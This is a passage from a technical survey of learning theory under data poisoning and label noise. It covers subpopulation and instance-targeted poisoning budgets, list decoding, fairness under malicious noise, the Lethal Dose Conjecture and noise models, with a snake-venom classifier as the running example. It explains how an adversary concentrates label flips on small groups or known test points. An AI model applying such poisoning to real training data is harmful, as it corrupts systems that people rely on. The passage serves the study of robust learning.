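In the last row, a 1 percent budget threatens a fifth of the data set. But if the minority labels are correct for the individual snakes they describe, the damage is also milder. The learner was already wrong about 45 percent of the group, and a reversal raises this to 55 percent. In general a reversal raises the error within the group by 1 − 2s. The adversary can afford groups with a total weight of η/(1/2 − s), so the overall error rises by

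(1 − 2s) × η/(1/2 − s) = 2η,

whatever s is. Natural disagreement spreads the same total damage over more of the population. If the minority labels are annotators' mistakes, there is no such compensation, because the learner was right about the whole group before the attack and is wrong about all of it afterward.

### Short lists when most of the data is bad

One half is the limit for a learner that must give a single answer. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies learners that may give several. A problem is list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can return a short list of answers that is guaranteed to include at least one close to the truth. The idea comes from coding theory, where Elias and Wozencraft proposed in the 1950s that a receiver should list every message that could have produced a garbled one when it has no unique reading (*List Learning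 with Attribute Noise*, 2020). Balcan, Blum and Vempala applied the idea to clustering in 2008.

Suppose we want the average length of a snake species, and only 20 percent of the measurements are genuine. The adversary can arrange the other 80 percent into four clusters that look like the genuine one but have different centers. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) uses an example of this kind to explain why a single answer is impossible. A list of possible answers has to include all five centers, but it doesn't have to be much longer, because the data can contain only five separate clusters of that size.

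Bad measurements that lie close to the genuine ones can't shift the average far, and those that lie far away form clusters of their own. Charikar and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm that returns a list of candidate means and also works in high dimensions. If at most half of the data is genuine, some candidate on the list is within about σ/√(1 − η) of the true mean, up to logarithmic factors, where η is the corrupted fraction of the data and σ² bounds the variance in any direction. When 20 percent of the data is genuine, this distance is about 2.2σ, ignoring the logarithmic factors.

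Lists can also help against flipped labels if there are many possible labels. Suppose the app has to name the species, there are 50 names, and the adversary can change up to 14 of the 20 labels in one group. The true name keeps at least 6 labels. At most three names can have 6 or more, so a list of those names is short and always includes the right one.

Returning a list of answers doesn't help when there are only two labels, because the list for a doubtful group is just "venomous, harmless". If ten species have evenly split labels, a list that is certain to include the correct labeling of all ten needs 2^10 = 1,024 entries. If the adversary can flip half of the whole training set, the labels may contain no information that could shorten the list.

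Charikar and colleagues treat everything outside one genuine distribution as suspect. Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, consider data with k genuine groups, some of which are smaller than the bad part of the data. The task is to find the mean of each group without knowing in advance which points belong together. Here the adversary can invent groups. If three genuine groups make up 60, 30 and 2 percent of the data and 8 percent is bad, it can create four fake groups as large as the smallest genuine one. Any list that is sure to include all the genuine means then needs at least

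k + η/γ = 3 + 8/2 = 7

entries, where γ is the weight of the smallest group.

The algorithm of Dmitriev and colleagues comes within a constant factor of this overhead if the groups are far enough apart. It splits the data into parts that each contain at most one genuine group, then estimates a mean in each part. For normally distributed groups, the error for a group of weight γ is on the order of √log((η + γ)/γ) standard deviations, which no method can improve by more than a constant factor. Earlier methods had an error of √log(1/γ_min) for every group, where γ_min is the weight of the smallest group, so the large groups lost accuracy because the list had to include the small ones.

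A list is useful only if we have information from outside the data, such as a few trusted examples, to pick the right entry. Even then, the chosen answer is no more accurate than the best entry. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that no earlier proof technique could guarantee an entry very close to the truth, even with unlimited computing time, and addresses this problem.

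### When the learner must also treat groups equally

One response to attacks on small groups is to require the learner to treat all groups alike. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) prove in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* that such requirements also have limits under malicious noise. One requirement they study is demographic parity, under which a bank's classifier, for example, must approve the same share of applicants in each of two groups. Unfairness is the difference between the two shares.

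Let γ be the weight of the smaller group. For a certain hypothesis class, every learner that must choose from it faces some distribution and adversary for which, with probability at least one half, its unfairness exceeds that of the best classifier by at least

η/(2γ(1 − γ)(1 − η)), or by 1 if this is larger than 1.

More data does not reduce the excess. At η = 1 percent, the excess is about 6 percentage points if the smaller group makes up 10 percent of the population, 26 points if it makes up 2 percent, and 51 points if it makes up 1 percent. If the group makes up half a percent, the excess reaches 100 points, so the classifier approves everyone in one group and no one in the other.

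The proof uses the method of induced distributions, which Diochnos also uses for plain malicious noise. Konstantinov and Lampert construct two populations that differ only on two rare kinds of applicant, and two classifiers, one better for each population. The adversary inserts applicants of the rare kinds with both the label and the group membership switched, until the data from the two populations look the same.

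An adversary who can only flip labels is weaker here. It cannot change how unfair a given classifier looks, because approval rates depend only on the classifier's answers and on group membership. Labels do matter for equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among applicants who deserve approval. Konstantinov and Lampert prove a similar bound for it, with the share of deserving applicants from the smaller group in place of γ.

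They also prove that the harm can occur without any loss of accuracy, so a bank that monitored only its error rate would miss it. In a second construction, the learner returns a classifier with the lowest possible error, but its excess unfairness is η/(2γ), or 25 points for a group of 2 percent.

These bounds depend on the hypothesis class. If it contains a classifier that approves everyone, a learner can always return it and be perfectly fair, though useless. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, enlarge the class in a more useful way. Their learner may take any classifier h and, with some probability p that can differ between groups, ignore it and answer at random. They require the result to look fair on the poisoned data, and measure how much accuracy it loses compared with the best fair classifier on clean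 data.

| Requirement | What must match across groups | Loss of accuracy an adversary can force |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share approved | On the order of η |
| Calibration | Each stated probability must be correct within each group | At most on the order of η |
| Equal opportunity | Share approved among the deserving | On the order of √η |
| Equalized odds | Shares approved among the deserving and among the undeserving | A constant, however small η is |
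| Predictive parity | Share of approvals that are deserved | A constant, however small η is |

Randomization helps with demographic parity. Suppose the best classifier approves half of each group, the smaller group is 2 percent of the population, and η is 1 percent. The adversary inserts applicants whom this classifier approves into the smaller group, raising the group's apparent approval rate from 50 to 67 percent. The learner can bring that rate back to 50 percent by rejecting a quarter of the group's approved applicants at random. This reverses the decision for one eighth of the group's original members, or 0.25 percent of the population, so overall accuracy barely changes. A smaller group needs a larger correction, but its errors also make up less of the total.

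The small group fares much worse. Its real approval rate has fallen from 50 to 37 percent, so a classifier that looks fair on the poisoned data is 13 points short of fair on clean data. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that overall accuracy can stay optimal while almost all the information about the smaller group is lost. They describe Konstantinov and Lampert's earlier result as a constant loss of accuracy, but the extra error guaranteed by those theorems is never more than η/(1 − η), and only the unfairness becomes large. Randomization therefore addresses the concern about accuracy more fully than the one about fairness.

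For predictive parity, it doesn't help even with accuracy. If the smaller group has weight η, the adversary can add a copy of every example in it with the opposite label, the same attack that Jagielski and colleagues use in their proof. At most half of the approvals in that group then appear deserved, whichever classifier the learner uses. To satisfy predictive parity, the learner must make its approvals in the large group equally unreliable, so an attack on a tiny group damages the predictions for everyone.

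Defenses often assume an honest majority. In collaborative learning, several clients train a shared model without pooling their data, and some of them may try to make it unfair. *Fairis* (2026) proposes a defense that limits each client's influence according to a fairness score. It assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that every client reports its score honestly. Even if both assumptions hold, malicious clients can still hold most of the data for one group. For example, if three of ten hospitals are malicious and they treat most of the patients with a rare disease, the adversary controls most of the data about that disease.

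## How does the hypothesis class limit the damage at a single test point?

In instance-targeted poisoning, the adversary knows the test point in advance and can use all its flips to change the learner's prediction there. The hypothesis class determines how many test points are vulnerable to this attack. A few flips can make a wrong prediction plausible only if some hypothesis in the class makes that prediction and still fits nearly all the other training labels.

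### The order of moves

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, describe the attack as a game:

1. The adversary chooses the data distribution D.
2. Chance draws n training examples and one target example (x, y), all independently from D.
3. The adversary sees the training set and the target, and changes up to ηn of the training examples.
4. The learner receives the changed training set, without knowing the target, and returns a classifier h.
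5. The learner wins if h(x) = y.

In this setting, the adversary can choose a different poisoned training set for each test point, whereas under nasty noise it must choose one set before the test points arrive. The learner's error is therefore the share of test points that the adversary could make it misclassify by attacking each one separately.

In step 3 the adversary may replace whole examples, so a learner that withstands this adversary also withstands label flipping. The attacks below change only labels, so the limits they establish also hold for label flipping.

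### When the budget shrinks relative to the data

*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, by Ji Gao, Amin Karbasi and Mohammad Mahmoody, proves that in the realizable setting, every PAC-learnable class remains learnable if the adversary's budget of b examples grows more slowly than the sample size n.

If the adversary cannot see the learner's random choices, the learner can train on a random subsample of √(n/b) examples. With a million photographs and a budget of b = 100, the subsample contains 100 photographs, and the probability that any of them is poisoned is at most 1 percent. The subsample grows with n, so the error goes to zero.

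If the adversary can see those choices, it will poison the subsample. The learner can instead split the training set into √(bn) parts, train a classifier on each and take a majority vote. In the same example, there are 10,000 parts of 100 photographs, and the adversary can flip labels in at most 100 of them. However, the majority vote of classifiers in H may not be in H. Learners that may return a classifier outside H are called improper, and those that always return one in H are called proper.

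### Flipping an interval around the target

The results are very different when the attacker's budget is a fixed share of the data, however small. Gao and colleagues show this for halfspaces, rules that divide space with a plane through the origin and give each side one label.

The inputs lie on two horizontal circles in three-dimensional space, one above the origin and one below. Points on the upper circle have label 1 and points on the lower circle have label 0, so a horizontal plane separates the two classes. The adversary flips every label in a short arc of weight η/3 centered on the target and in the arc exactly opposite it on the other circle. This uses about two thirds of the budget, which leaves room for chance variation in the number of examples in the arcs.

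A tilted plane that cuts off just these two arcs and the target between them fits the poisoned data perfectly, so ERM returns that plane or one close to it. ERM cannot return a plane that classifies the target correctly, because that plane would have to separate the target from the flipped examples on either side while also fitting the unflipped examples farther along the circle, and a plane can cut off only one arc of a circle.

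The attack also defeats every other proper PAC learner. Any plane that classifies the target correctly disagrees with the flipped labels on at least half of each arc, so its error on the poisoned distribution is at least η/3. But some plane fits that distribution perfectly, so a PAC learner with enough data must bring its error on that distribution below η/3, and it therefore misclassifies the target.

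If the target is always at the center of the arc, an improper learner could avoid the error there by following the flipped labels everywhere except in a tiny gap around the center. The adversary prevents this by moving the arcs a random distance, so that the target may be anywhere inside them. A learner that reproduces nearly all the flipped labels then almost certainly reproduces the one at the target.

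Under untargeted poisoning with η = 0.1 percent, the 2η bound implies that no single poisoned training set can push ERM's error much above 0.2 percent. At the same η, an adversary who sees the target before poisoning the data can make ERM wrong about practically any point. In the terms of the snake species example, every point on the circles belongs to a small group that the class can relabel without making a mistake elsewhere.

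That data distribution is artificial, but Gao and colleagues also consider halfspaces with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. There, the share of the data an adversary must flip to change most predictions is on the order of 1/√d. With n training examples, a budget of n/(502√d) flips leaves about 99 percent of points safe, while 20n/√d flips are enough to defeat any proper PAC learner at 99 percent of them. In 10,000 dimensions these budgets are 0.002 percent and 20 percent of the data, and the theorem doesn't settle what happens between them. To change the answer at a point, the adversary has to tilt the boundary past it, and the number of flips this takes is proportional to the angle. In high dimensions most of the sphere lies very close to any given boundary, so a slight tilt is usually enough.

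### The best possible error

The interval attack assumes a learner that keeps refining its classifier as data accumulate. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, study a learner that deliberately stops refining. They prove that in the realizable setting the best achievable error is on the order of

ηd,

where d is now the VC dimension of H.

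Their learner also trains on separate parts and votes, but it fixes the size of the parts in advance. It makes about 7ηn parts of about 1/(7η) examples each. The argument has three steps:

- On m clean examples, a standard algorithm has an expected error of at most d/(m + 1). A classifier trained on one clean part is therefore wrong about the target with probability at most 7ηd.
- The adversary can change ηn examples, so it reaches at most one sixth of the parts, allowing for rounding.
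- For the vote to go wrong, at least one third of the classifiers must have been wrong even without the attack. On average a share of at most 7ηd are wrong, so by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most 3 × 7ηd = 21ηd.

Hanneke and colleagues leave more slack in the last step and state a bound of 42ηd.

For halfspaces in three dimensions, d is 3, so at η = 0.1 percent their bound is 12.6 percent, while ERM's error is close to 100 percent. The two flipped arcs together contain less than 0.07 percent of the data, and each part has about 143 examples, so roughly 90 percent of the parts contain no flipped label. This is consistent with the theorem about intervals because the learner is not a PAC learner in the strict sense. Its parts stay the same size however much data it has, so its error on clean data never falls to zero.

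The lower bound uses d inputs that H can label in all 2^d ways. Hanneke and colleagues give d − 1 of them probability η/2 each, give the last one the remaining probability, and pick the true labels at random. If the target is one of the d − 1 inputs, the training set contains ηn/2 copies of it on average, and at least half the time it contains no more than ηn, so the adversary can relabel every copy. If the learner's prediction follows the labels on those copies, the adversary can make it wrong. If the prediction doesn't depend on those labels, it is wrong half the time, because the true label was random and the other inputs carry no information about it. The error is therefore at least ηd/32, even for a randomized learner, though the formal statement caps this bound at 1 percent.

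Hanneke and colleagues list the large gap between the constants 42 and 1/32 as an open problem. For large samples, the argument about two possible truths gives a better lower bound. We can make the light inputs almost four times as heavy, with weights just below 2η, and have the adversary flip the label on each copy of the target with probability 1/2. The labels on the target then carry no information, so the learner is wrong half the time on inputs with a total weight of nearly 2η(d − 1). Its error is therefore about η(d − 1), provided the weights sum to at most 1.

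Voting makes this learner improper. For halfspaces, Hanneke and colleagues also construct a proper learner with an error of at most 20ηd³. They do not know whether a proper learner can achieve an error proportional to d.

### How the subpopulation theorem fits in

The class of all labelings of k groups has VC dimension k. If the groups are equally large, each has a weight of 1/k, and an adversary who knows the target can produce a tie in its group with a budget of

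η = 1/(2k).

At that point ηd is 1/2, so the theorem about groups and the general rate give the same threshold, up to a constant factor, at which the learner fails completely. A learner that gives each group one label is also no safer if the adversary knows only the target's group. When the clean labels in the group agree, the attack is the same for all its members.

If the groups are equal and the clean labels within each group agree, a majority vote makes no errors while η is below 1/(2k). Above that threshold, its error jumps to 100 percent instead of growing in proportion to η. Gradual growth comes from unequal groups. Suppose there are 100,000 photographs, with 24,000 of one common species and 1,900 of each of 40 rare ones, and η is 1 percent, or 1,000 flips. Reversing the majority label of a rare species takes 951 flips, so an adversary who doesn't know the target can reverse only one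 species, for an overall error of 1.9 percent. An adversary who knows the target can cause an error whenever it belongs to a rare species, which is 76 percent of the time. If there were only ten rare species of that size and the remaining photographs were of the common one, this would fall to 19 percent.

The number of species matters here because the class can relabel each one separately. If the class instead contains only rules that compare a species' length with a cutoff, it has VC dimension 1, and only species close to the cutoff are at risk. Their total weight is about 4η, regardless of the number of species.

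### Deterministic learners and noisy labels

All of this holds in the realizable setting. In the agnostic setting, the target's label may be random, and the adversary sees it.

Suppose venomous and harmless individuals of one species look alike and are equally common, so no classifier can exceed 50 percent accuracy on them. As in the example from Hu and colleagues, a few hundred flips in a training set of 100,000 labels are enough to decide the majority label for that species. An adversary who knows whether the next snake is venomous can make the wrong label the majority, so a learner that takes a majority vote is wrong practically every time. An adversary who knew the species but not the snake's label could not raise the error above 50 percent.

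Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has this weakness, even if H contains only two rules. They consider one input on which the rules disagree, and let p be the probability that its label is 1. The learner must predict 0 when all the training labels are 0 and 1 when they are all 1, because otherwise it fails without any attack. As p rises from 0 to 1, the probability that the learner predicts 1 goes continuously from 0 to 1, though not necessarily steadily, so it is exactly one half at some value q of p.

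The adversary chooses a value of p at or near q. Half of the training sets that q produces lead to one answer and half to the other. A theorem by Michel Talagrand implies that, ignoring a logarithmic factor, almost every such training set is within a small multiple of √n changes of one that leads to the other answer. The adversary can therefore make the learner give the wrong answer for the target. With another η′n flips, it can start from a value of p that is η′ farther from one half, where the best rule does better, and make the training labels look as if they came from q.

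The theorem itself seems to claim much less. It gives an error of at least

2·OPT + Ω(η′) − O(1/n),

where OPT is the error of the best rule in H, and Ω and O hide constant factors. But the proof shows that OPT is at most 1/2 − η′ while the learner's error is at least 1 − O(1/n), and the formula follows from these two facts. Stating the result as a multiple of OPT makes it comparable with a guarantee that Hanneke and colleagues prove for a deterministic learner, whose error is at most C·OPT plus a term on the order of ηd. The theorem shows that C cannot be below 2. When OPT is close to one half such a guarantee is empty, which is why an error near 1 is compatible with it. When OPT is small, a deterministic learner can still do well.

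### What randomness buys

Chornomaz and colleagues show that a randomized learner avoids this failure. Its excess error (its error minus OPT) is at most on the order of √(dη), and no learner can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

For the species that is half venomous, the learner can take a majority vote among about 1/η randomly chosen labels instead of all of them. If η is 1 percent, the adversary can flip 1,000 of the 100,000 labels and change the split from 50:50 to 51:49. A vote among all the labels is then always wrong, but a vote among 101 randomly chosen labels is wrong only 58 percent of the time. The excess error is 8 percentage points instead of 50.

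A smaller sample is less accurate when one label is more common than the other in the species. If 55 percent of the snakes were venomous, a clean sample of 101 labels would have a "harmless" majority about 16 percent of the time. This adds only about 1.6 points to the error, because the two answers are nearly equally accurate. With samples of about 1/η labels, this added error and the damage from poisoning are each at most on the order of √η.

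Small samples do not work as well for more complicated classes, because a few changed examples in a small sample can completely change what a learner returns. For a finite class H, Chornomaz and colleagues instead choose a rule h at random, with a probability proportional to

exp(−t × h's training error), where t = √(ln |H| / η).

Changing a share η of the training set changes each rule's training error by at most η, so it multiplies or divides each rule's probability by at most exp(2tη). Lowering t therefore makes the learner more stable but weakens its preference for accurate rules, and this choice of t balances the two. Researchers in differential privacy use the same method to limit how much an algorithm's output depends on any one person's data. For an infinite class, the learner first draws a subsample small enough that it probably contains no corrupted example, and uses it to choose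 a finite list of representative rules.

The lower bound for a single input again uses the probability that the learner answers 1. For the learner to have small excess error on clean data, this probability must rise from near 0 to near 1 as p goes from slightly below to slightly above one half, over a distance on the order of √η. So at some p in that range, shifting p by η in either direction must change the probability by an amount on the order of √η. The adversary chooses that p and shifts the training labels away from the target's label.

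When d inputs are equally common, the adversary can use its whole budget on the target's share of the data and corrupt a fraction ηd of it, which is η/γ with γ = 1/d. The excess error is then √(dη), as long as the labels of the other inputs carry no information about the target's. Chornomaz and colleagues ensure this by drawing each input's label probability independently at random. They also show that for every learner there is one fixed distribution on which the excess error reaches this level at infinitely many sample sizes, so the bound doesn't depend on changing the distribution as the developer collects more data.

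### Can the adversary see the random bits?

If the adversary knows which 101 labels the learner will sample, the defense fails. The majority label typically leads by about 10 in that sample, so flipping around five of the majority labels reverses the outcome.

A learner can avoid this by using its randomness differently. It computes the share v of all possible samples that have a "venomous" majority, then draws one random number r between 0 and 1 and answers "venomous" if r is at most v. In the example, the adversary can move v only between about 0.42 and 0.58. If the target is venomous, the best attack is to push v down to 0.42, whether or not the adversary knows r. The attack succeeds when r is above 0.42, which happens 58 percent of the time. An adversary who sees r knows in advance whether the attack will work but cannot make it work more often.

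Chornomaz and colleagues prove that any learner can be converted in this way without increasing its worst-case excess error on any distribution. A developer could therefore publish the random seed before the adversary changes the data. However, the adversary must choose D before it learns r. Once r is fixed, the learner is deterministic, and an adversary who could still choose D would pick a species for which v is very close to r.

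### A corrupted share as a limit on useful data

The two rates have a simple relation to learning from clean data (ignoring constants and logarithmic factors):

| Setting | Best error guarantee with N clean examples | Best error guarantee when the adversary corrupts a share η |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable | d/N | dη |
| Agnostic (excess error) | √(d/N) | √(dη) |

In each row, replacing N with 1/η turns the first guarantee into the second. Against a targeted adversary who controls 1 percent of the data, a training set of any size gives about the same guarantee as 100 clean examples. This is why the learners above use parts or samples of about 1/η examples. Larger ones would usually contain several corrupted examples.

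The Lethal Dose Conjecture claims a relation of this kind for each individual task and test point. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, consider an input x₀ whose correct answer is its most likely label. Let n₀ be the smallest number of clean examples with which some plausible learner gives that answer with at least a fixed probability. The conjecture is that, for every plausible learner and every training set size n, an adversary who knows the clean distribution can reduce the learner to guessing by inserting and removing on the order of

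n/n₀

examples on average. An input that is easy to learn would tolerate more poison than a hard one. Wang and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a 1 is usually easier to recognize than a 6, 8 or 9.

The plausibility requirement excludes learners that ignore the data. In bijection uncovering, one of the cases that Wang and colleagues prove, the learner must match k names to k species. If two names are swapped throughout the training set, a plausible learner must swap them in its answers too. The learner needs on the order of k clean photographs. To defeat it, the adversary can pick one of the k names at random and swap it with the target's true name everywhere. The learner's probability of giving the true name is then its average probability over all k names, which is 1/k. The swap relabels about 2/k of the photographs, so the share of poisoned labels the learner can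 tolerate is inversely proportional to the number of clean photographs it needs.

In the second proved case, instance memorization, many inputs are equally common and their labels are unrelated. This is the model with equal groups and free labeling. The adversary needs to swap labels only on copies of the target. With two labels and k inputs, it relabels all the copies half the time and none otherwise, so it changes the labels on an average of 1/(2k) of the data. This is the same fraction as for the tie in the subpopulation result. Wang and colleagues also prove the relation for classes that form round normal distributions around unknown centers.

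Two theorems give the conjecture general support. Both concern pairs of distributions U and V with different right answers at x₀, where δ is the total variation distance between U and V. The first shows that a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell them apart. The second shows that an adversary can make data from U look exactly like data from V by changing a fraction δ of it on average. This is the same argument about two possible truths as before. The theorems do not prove the conjecture, because a learner may need many more than 1/δ examples.

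With noisy labels, the conjecture seems to be false as stated. Suppose 55 percent of a species' labels are "venomous" and a plausible learner may take a majority vote. About 270 clean labels (n₀) are enough for it to find the more common label with 95 percent probability. For a training set of 100,000 labels (n), n/n₀ is about 370, so the conjecture predicts that a few hundred changes will defeat every learner. But "venomous" leads by about 10,000 across the full training set. To make the majority vote wrong half the time, the adversary has to flip about 5,000 labels half the time, or 2,500 on average. If the split is 51 to 49, n/n₀ is about 15, but the adversary needs about 500 flips on average. No fixed constant can close this gap, because the number of flips needed is proportional to n/√n₀ and the gap keeps widening as the split approaches 50:50. The agnostic rate in the table avoids this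 problem because the right answer there is the individual snake's own label, which the adversary knows.

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) still describes the claim as a conjecture, with proofs for bijection uncovering and instance memorization. It also warns against applying the conjecture to untargeted attacks, because the poisoned training sets that cause errors at different test points may be incompatible.

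## Which restrictions on the noise and the data make the true labels recoverable?

In the attacks so far, an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt. If each label instead flips independently with a probability η below one half, wrong labels rarely form the majority in a large group of examples.

Suppose a species has 50 photographs with the same true label, and η is 0.2. On average ten labels flip, and a majority vote is in danger only if at least 25 do. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that an average of independent, bounded quantities strays far from its mean. For a group of m labels, it puts the probability that half or more of them flip at no more than

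exp(−2m(1/2 − η)²) = exp(−2 × 50 × 0.3²) = exp(−9),

or about 1 in 8,000. (The exact probability is about 2 in a million.) If the training set contains 20 such species, the probability that any of them loses its correct majority is at most 0.25 percent. An adversary who could place the same 200 flips freely would reverse seven of the 20 species, at 26 flips each.

To protect k groups at once with probability 1 − δ, it is enough that each has

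m ≥ 2 ln(k/δ)/(1 − 2η)²

labels. For 5,000 species and δ = 1 percent, this is 73 photographs per species at η = 0.2, about 660 at η = 0.4 and about 66,000 at η = 0.49. Small groups stay at risk. At η = 0.2, a species with three photographs gets the wrong majority 10 percent of the time.

The calculation assumes that the flips are independent. If one annotator misidentifies a species and labels all 50 photographs of it, all 50 labels are wrong, and they carry no more information than a single label.

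### Minimizing mistakes under random noise

The same reasoning works for other hypothesis classes. If a classifier h has error R(h) on clean data, it disagrees with a noisy label either because h is wrong and the label is intact, or because h is right and the label has flipped. The probability of disagreement is therefore

(1 − η)R(h) + η(1 − R(h)) = η + (1 − 2η)R(h).

If each label is flipped at random with probability η, a classifier's expected error on the noisy labels increases with R(h), its error on the true labels, as long as η is below one half. Random noise therefore leaves the ranking of the classifiers unchanged. Diochnos points out that this holds even if no classifier in the class is perfect.

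The noise does make the differences smaller. On clean data, the true rule beats a rule with error ε by a margin of ε, and on noisy data by only ε(1 − 2η). ERM picks a good rule if the training set is large enough to measure every rule's disagreement rate to within half that margin. For a finite class H in the realizable setting, Hoeffding's inequality gives Angluin and Laird's sample size,

n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/(ε²(1 − 2η_b)²),

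where η_b is a known upper limit on η. For infinite classes, a term based on the VC dimension replaces ln |H|.

For the 32 ways of labeling five species, with ε = 2 percent, δ = 1 percent and η_b = 0.2, the formula gives about 122,000 photographs, far more than a majority vote needs. By the earlier formula, 35 photographs of each species are enough to label all five correctly with probability 99 percent, and a training set of 3,000 photographs almost certainly contains that many, even for a species with a weight of 2 percent. Laird later proved a bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², which fits the species example better.

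The learner doesn't have to know the bound η_b in advance. In the realizable setting, the true rule disagrees with the noisy labels at rate η and every other rule disagrees at least as often, so the smallest disagreement rate in the class estimates η. Angluin and Laird use this in a procedure that tries the limits 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, halving the distance to one half each time. Each round draws a larger sample, and the procedure stops if some rule's disagreement rate is below the current limit by a safety margin. If η is 0.3, it doesn't stop at 1/4 and most likely stops at 3/8, or at 7/16 at the latest. The total sample size grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², up to logarithmic factors.

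This procedure cannot detect targeted poisoning. If an adversary relabels all 20 photographs of the rare species, the rule that classifies the species as harmless fits every training label. The smallest disagreement rate is then zero, and the procedure stops in its first round.

### Why a malicious adversary can be harmless and a modest budget ruinous

Under malicious classification noise, each label becomes available to the adversary with probability η, and the adversary chooses whether to flip it. Robert Sloan proved that ERM needs no more examples in this setting than under random noise.

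In Diochnos's version of the proof, we imagine that the adversary first flips every label it can, which produces ordinary random noise, and then restores the labels it would rather leave correct. Each restored label agrees with the true rule, so the true rule makes one fewer mistake, while any other rule's number of mistakes changes by at most one. Restoring labels therefore never shrinks the true rule's lead over a bad rule, so the adversary does best by flipping every label it can, as in random noise. Diochnos calls the name "malicious" something of a paradox, since the malicious sample generally contains fewer wrong labels than the random one.

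Yet his chapter also contains the example mentioned earlier, in which a budget slightly above ε/2 drives ERM's error to ε or more by reversing the majority in selected groups. (Each group there consists of the strings of zeros and ones that have the same number of ones.)

The two results are compatible because a flip budget limits only the corrupted share of the whole training set, whereas random selection at rate η also keeps the corrupted share of every large group to roughly η. Suppose there are 50 species with 2,000 photographs each. With 5,005 flips, about 5 percent of the labels, a poisoner can flip a majority of the labels in each of five species and cause an error of 10 percent. Under malicious classification noise at a rate of 5 percent, the adversary may corrupt about as many labels in total, but only about 100 in any one species. The probability that it can corrupt half the labels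 of a given species is below exp(−810).

Sloan's theorem also needs the realizable setting. Suppose 55 photographs of a species show venomous individuals and 45 show harmless ones, and η is 0.2. Random noise leaves an average of 53 "venomous" labels and 47 "harmless" ones. An adversary with the same opportunities can flip only the "venomous" labels, about 11 of them, which leaves 44 "venomous" and 56 "harmless". The restoring argument fails here because the best rule, which labels the whole species "venomous", is wrong about 45 of the photographs. When the adversary passes up a chance to flip one of those 45 labels, the rule disagrees with a label that random noise would have changed to "venomous".

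### Flip rates that vary from input to input

Annotators mislabel some inputs, such as certain snakes, more often than others. Massart noise allows for this by giving each input x its own flip probability η(x), with a common upper limit η_b below one half.

In the realizable setting, Massart noise is a special case of malicious classification noise at rate η_b. When the adversary gets a chance to change the label of x, it can flip the label with probability η(x)/η_b, which reproduces Massart noise exactly. The sample size for ERM therefore also applies to Massart noise. For 50 photographs of one species and a rate or limit of 0.2, the noise models compare as follows.

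| Noise model | Flips among the 50 labels |
|---|---|
| Random classification noise | 10 on average |
| Massart noise | At most 10 on average |
| Malicious classification noise | At most 10 on average |
| Nasty classification noise, 1,000 labels in all | Up to 50, if the adversary wishes |

Tsybakov noise relaxes the upper limit. The flip probability may come arbitrarily close to one half, but only on a small part of the population. In one formulation,

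Pr[η(x) ≥ 1/2 − t] ≤ A t^(α/(1−α))

for every t up to 1/2, where A is positive and α lies between 0 and 1. With A = 1 and α = 1/2, for example, inputs with a flip rate of 0.49 or more can make up at most 1 percent of the population. A learner may need tens of thousands of labels to get such a species right, but if it gives up on those species, its overall error rises by no more than 1 percentage point.

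### Flip rates that differ by class

Random noise can defeat a majority vote if the flip rate depends on the true label. Suppose annotators mislabel 60 percent of photographs of venomous snakes and 10 percent of photographs of harmless ones. A venomous species is then labeled "venomous" in about 40 percent of its photographs, so a majority vote classifies it as harmless however many photographs there are. But a harmless species is labeled "venomous" in only about 10 percent, so a learner that places its cutoff between 10 and 40 percent classifies both correctly.

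The usual condition for this kind of noise is that the two flip rates add up to less than 1, and in this example they add up to 0.7. Without the condition, the same labels would have a second explanation. The species labelled venomous 40 percent of the time could be harmless with a flip rate of 0.4, and the species labelled venomous 10 percent of the time could be venomous with a flip rate of 0.9.

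Here the true labels within each species agree. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, a longer version of a paper by Scott, Blanchard and Handy, let the classes overlap, so that two snakes with the same features can have different true labels. The noisy data are then ambiguous even if the flip rates add up to less than 1. Suppose the only feature is the snake's pattern, and 1,000 photographs have these labels:

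| Pattern | Labeled "harmless" | Labeled "venomous" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 400 | 150 |
| Banded | 100 | 350 |

Suppose annotators label 27 percent of plain snakes and 78 percent of banded ones as venomous. If every label is correct, these are the true proportions of venomous snakes. But the same proportions would appear if all plain snakes were harmless, all banded ones were venomous, and the annotators mislabeled 27 percent of the plain snakes and 22 percent of the banded ones. No amount of data can distinguish the two cases. An app that warns its users whenever the chance of venom exceeds 10 percent should warn about plain snakes in the first case but not in the second.

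Under both explanations, banded snakes are more likely to be venomous than plain ones. Blanchard and colleagues prove more generally that if a majority of the labels are correct on average, in the sense defined below, the noisy data rank inputs in the right order, and the noise affects only where the cutoff belongs.

To fix the cutoff, they need two conditions. Write π₀ for the share of wrong labels among the photographs labeled "harmless" and π₁ for the share among those labeled "venomous". The first condition is

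π₀ + π₁ < 1.

The second restriction is mutual irreducibility, which requires that neither class's true distribution of features be a mixture that contains the other class's distribution. This condition fails if every label in the table is correct, because the harmless snakes (80 percent plain, 20 percent banded) then match a mixture of two sevenths of the venomous distribution (30 percent plain, 70 percent banded) and five sevenths plain snakes. The condition holds if pattern determines venom, because then no harmless snake is banded and no venomous one is plain.

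For any two different observed distributions, Blanchard and colleagues prove that exactly one explanation meets both conditions. The learner can compute it from two numbers. Let a be the largest share of the "venomous"-labeled distribution that fits inside the "harmless"-labeled one, and b the reverse. Each is the smallest ratio of the two distributions over all inputs, so here a = 0.2/0.7 = 2/7 and b = 0.3/0.8 = 3/8. Then

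π₀ = a(1 − b)/(1 − ab) = 0.2 and π₁ = b(1 − a)/(1 − ab) = 0.3,

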